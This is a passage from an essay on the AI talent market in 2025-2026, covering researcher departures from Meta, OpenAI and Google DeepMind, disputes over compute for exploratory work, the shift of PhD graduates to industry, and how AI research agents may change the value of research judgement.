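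Meta had hired more than 50 researchers from competitors by October 2025, according to *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs amid ongoing reorganization* (Silberling, 2025). Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the superintelligence team in its first two months, but these included engineers, a product leader and people who had worked at Meta for years. Meta confirmed that Ethan Knight had left its core group, TBD Lab, within weeks of joining. It said that two other researchers who left had belonged to the larger organisation rather than TBD Lab, a distinction that The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) called hair-splitting.

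We can't calculate a retention rate from these reports. Even if all eight people who left had been new recruits, they would have been less than a sixth of the more than 50 recruited, so the stories of a mass exodus were exaggerated. The reports also don't cover the following year. Tulloch did eventually join Meta, but *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he was leaving by September 2026, having put off his departure until Meta launched its new Muse models.

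Meta's rebuilt team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called it Meta's most credible model yet, but on most benchmarks it scored below two freely available Chinese models released at about the same time. Even on optimistic assumptions, Kan and colleagues did not expect Meta to match OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of the year. A company can assemble a competent team quickly by offering high pay, but doing so has not put Meta ahead of its competitors.

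Adding top performers to a team may also stop helping at some point. A 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, cited by Fortune (2025), found that beyond a certain point, additional high performers made results marginally worse. This is weak evidence about AI laboratories, because financial analysts don't have to share one enormous training run. If anything, having to share scarce chips should cause more conflict among top researchers.

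### Compute, mission and choice of problem

Many researchers say they also move for access to compute, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). These reasons are hard to separate from pay, because the companies with the most chips can usually offer the most money too. Researchers may also give these reasons because they sound better than saying they moved for the money.

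Thinking Machines' history suggests that research money and a founder's title are not always enough to keep researchers. Three members of its early team, including Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and another left for xAI in March, according to The Next Web (2026). By August Metz had moved again, to Meta (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Thinking Machines had reportedly fired one of the three who returned to OpenAI, so not every departure was a choice about research.

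Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, which should help it recruit. But Meta will use a meaningful part of that compute for advertising and recommendations. Researchers care about how much compute they can use for their own experiments, and companies don't publicize that figure.

A company's mission can help or hurt recruiting. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried about people joining for the money. Meta's reputation apparently made some of its offers less attractive. A researcher told Fortune (2025) that people didn't trust the company after its earlier layoffs.

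Axios' list leaves out freedom to publish, perhaps because the leading companies now offer little of it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size, design or training data. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. A researcher who wants to build a public reputation therefore has to accept some secrecy in order to work with the largest computers.

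### Yann LeCun and Meta's research group

LeCun founded Meta's long-term research group, FAIR, in 2013. By 2025 FAIR had lost its leader, Joelle Pineau, and most of the researchers behind Meta's first Llama language model. Former employees told Fortune (2025) that the group was "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams. LeCun had disputed this description earlier that year, calling the change a new beginning for FAIR's long-term work, according to R&D World.

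In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit, roughly one in six, leaving just under 3,000. The cuts affected FAIR and the teams working on products and infrastructure. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reported that Meta spared TBD Lab, which trains its language models and includes many of the expensive recruits. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and would give each person more responsibility.

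That explanation may well be sincere, and the cuts were not aimed only at exploratory research. But a company that thought AI still needed a fundamental discovery would be unlikely to protect its language-model team while cutting the group most likely to look beyond language models.

LeCun confirmed in November that he was leaving. In an interview with the Financial Times, he called language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence and described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said FAIR had produced many new ideas, but the product teams had preferred safe, proven ones. He also objected to reporting to Wang, who had no research experience.

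His account mixes a scientific disagreement with a dispute about status, and he had just founded a company based on the opposite view. Still, both sides agree that Meta had decided to concentrate on language models and that LeCun could no longer expect it to give his alternative priority.

### David Silver and Google DeepMind

Silver left DeepMind with much less drama. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported his departure in January. According to Transformer, Silver later wrote that language, video and code models were "in good hands" without him, and that he wanted a place where "the full ambition of the reinforcement learning paradigm can flourish".

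The disagreement may have been mainly about the order of the work. In the podcast, Hassabis compared today's language models with AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which began by learning from human games. He thought researchers should first make the language models reliable and only then try to build a system that, like AlphaZero, discovers knowledge for itself. Silver wants to start with the second step. However much DeepMind respected Silver, it could hardly reorganise a company that sells Gemini around his choice.

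Hassabis also said that DeepMind had the broadest and deepest group of researchers, and that he would back it to succeed if more scientific innovations were needed. Within eight months the company had lost Silver, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper. Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic. DeepMind still has many researchers, but the three departures weaken Hassabis's argument because it relies on the depth of the group.

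### OpenAI's dispute over exploratory work

At OpenAI, researchers must apply to senior executives for computing "credits". In early 2026, the Financial Times spoke to ten current and former employees, and people close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who did not work on language models often got no credits, or too few to test their ideas. One former senior employee said that people outside the main projects felt like second-class citizens. The Irish Times republished the report as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

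Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI is the clearest case. He led the company's work on reasoning models and was in the core group behind o1 and o3. He then wanted to study continual learning and asked for more staff and compute. People close to him said the company's leaders refused and the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing language-model design was more promising. When Tworek left in January after seven years, he said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

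In his reply to the newspaper, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company had hundreds of projects, proposed by researchers, on questions beyond any single product. He also argued that releasing products improves research by giving researchers faster feedback. Chen and the critics could both be right about the projects, because OpenAI could run hundreds of small ones and still give each too little compute. If Tworek's idea needed a large experiment, permission to run a small one would not have helped.

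Events since then support Pachocki's decision, at least by his own criteria. OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, and its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A company with limited chips can't support every idea its distinguished employees believe in. But OpenAI's success doesn't show that Tworek's approach would have failed. He wanted models to keep learning after release, when their parameters still normally stay fixed.

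The other departures are weaker evidence about exploratory research. Andrea Vallone, who worked on how ChatGPT should treat users who become attached to it, reportedly considered the task impossible and left for Anthropic. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI's economic research was becoming less impartial. In April the leaders of OpenAI's science project and its video generator, Sora, left while the company was reorganising its products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Sora's staff had complained about a lack of resources, but they too were working on a product.

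### Noam Shazeer and new architectures

In June 2026 Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer and helped lead Gemini, left Google to join OpenAI. Google had brought him back less than two years earlier through a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, the chatbot company he had co-founded, according to Quartz (2026). The deal also paid for rights to the company's technology and for other members of its team.

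Shazeer's new title at OpenAI is Lead for Architecture Research, according to Pokee AI's *Transformer Co-Inventor Shazeer Joins OpenAI, Erasing Google's $2.7B Bet*. This is some evidence that OpenAI still cares about new designs. Hiring him makes sense if the company thinks the transformer may need a successor.

Hiring Shazeer makes equally good sense if OpenAI only wants a better transformer. When Chen welcomed him, he praised Shazeer's work on efficient decoding, which makes models cheaper to run, and on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Both made the existing approach more efficient without replacing it. Whether OpenAI gives Shazeer's team enough compute to develop a design that starts out worse than its current models could show whether it wants to improve the transformer or replace it.

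### Did language models set the field back?

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles and co-founded the prize for solving them, thinks the focus on language models has harmed the whole field. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by "five to 10 years". He made this claim in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their most advanced research and that excitement about language models had drawn attention and money away from everything else.

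He is right that leading companies publish less than they used to. When a company keeps a failed experiment secret, ten others may waste time repeating it. But companies have not kept everything secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model, a few months after OpenAI had introduced o1 without explaining how it worked.

Hassabis's view partly answers the second reason. He would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory longer and use it for science, and he admits that the commercial race makes rigorous research harder. But he also thinks the race has brought in far more resources and definitely accelerated progress. With more resources, exploratory research can grow even while its share shrinks. If total resources grow tenfold and the exploratory share falls from a half to a tenth, resources for exploratory research still double.

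This reply is more convincing about money and chips than about people. No company can multiply the number of gifted researchers by ten in a few years, so a field that attracts most of them takes them from others. By 2026, however, investors were giving start-ups pursuing other designs more than $1 billion at a time, so lack of money was no longer the main obstacle for the best-known critics.

Results on Chollet's own puzzles also count against him. Ordinary language models did badly on the first version, but in December 2024 o3 did very well. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance, though o3 was a language model trained with reinforcement learning and came from the company he had accused. He can still argue that researchers would have found something better sooner if more of them had been looking. Nobody can check that, and his estimate of five to ten years isn't based on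 a calculation.

### From universities to companies

Companies also employ a growing share of the people who might do long-term research. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 reports that in 2011 about 41% of new AI doctoral graduates in the United States and Canada went into industry, and about 42% took academic jobs. By 2022 the shares were 71% and 20%.

This trend is real, but its timing fits Chollet's charge poorly. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share going into industry had already reached nearly 70% in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. Most of the movement therefore happened during what Ilya Sutskever calls the age of research, when companies were also hiring people for speech recognition, image recognition and games.

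A move to industry doesn't necessarily end a researcher's exploratory work either. Google researchers invented the transformer, and AlphaZero also came from a company. Ahmed and colleagues also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A professor whose idea works only at scale may therefore be unable to demonstrate it. The greater loss may be independence, because a company can close a line of research across its whole laboratory at once, while professors at many universities are unlikely to all abandon the same idea at the same time.

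### What AI research agents change

AI agents now write much of the code for experiments and carry out a growing share of well-defined research, so programming speed matters less in hiring and, at least for now, judgement matters more. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. If its staff can prepare only 100, they run them all. If agents help them prepare 1,000, they have to reject nine out of ten. A researcher who picks experiments with a 10% chance of success will then get twice as many useful results from the same chips as one who picks experiments with a 5% chance.

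Agents may also take over part of this work. In the *TasteVal* study, Claude Opus 5.5 was already more efficient than human experts at choosing experiments on a given problem. Tworek and Pachocki, however, disagreed about whether a problem deserved a large share of the company's chips for an uncertain length of time. A company can't easily test an AI system's skill at such decisions, because the right answer may take years to become clear and nobody sees what the rejected project would have achieved.

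Automation could also change the best division of effort. Agents currently help most with well-specified tasks, which are more common in scaling than in exploratory work. In the earlier illustration, if agents doubled the value of scaling work without changing the value of exploratory work, v would fall from a half to a quarter, and the exploratory share would fall from 20% to 6%.

That calculation combines people and compute into one resource, but agents are a reason to consider them separately. If agents can do most of the incremental work, the company might move its compute towards scaling and its people towards the vague questions that agents handle badly. If it cut both the people and the compute for those questions, it would take researchers off the work where they still have the greatest advantage over agents.

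Some researchers are already planning for a time when AI agents need less help from them. Axios reports that they think their expertise will earn a premium for only a limited time, and that some want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Others are joining the effort to automate research. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the company in July 2026 and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors.

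A researcher who expects AI to do most research by 2028 has little reason to begin a project that would take until 2031, even if an employer offers the chips for it. If many researchers reason this way, a slow but promising alternative to language models could go untested, whether or not they are right about 2028.
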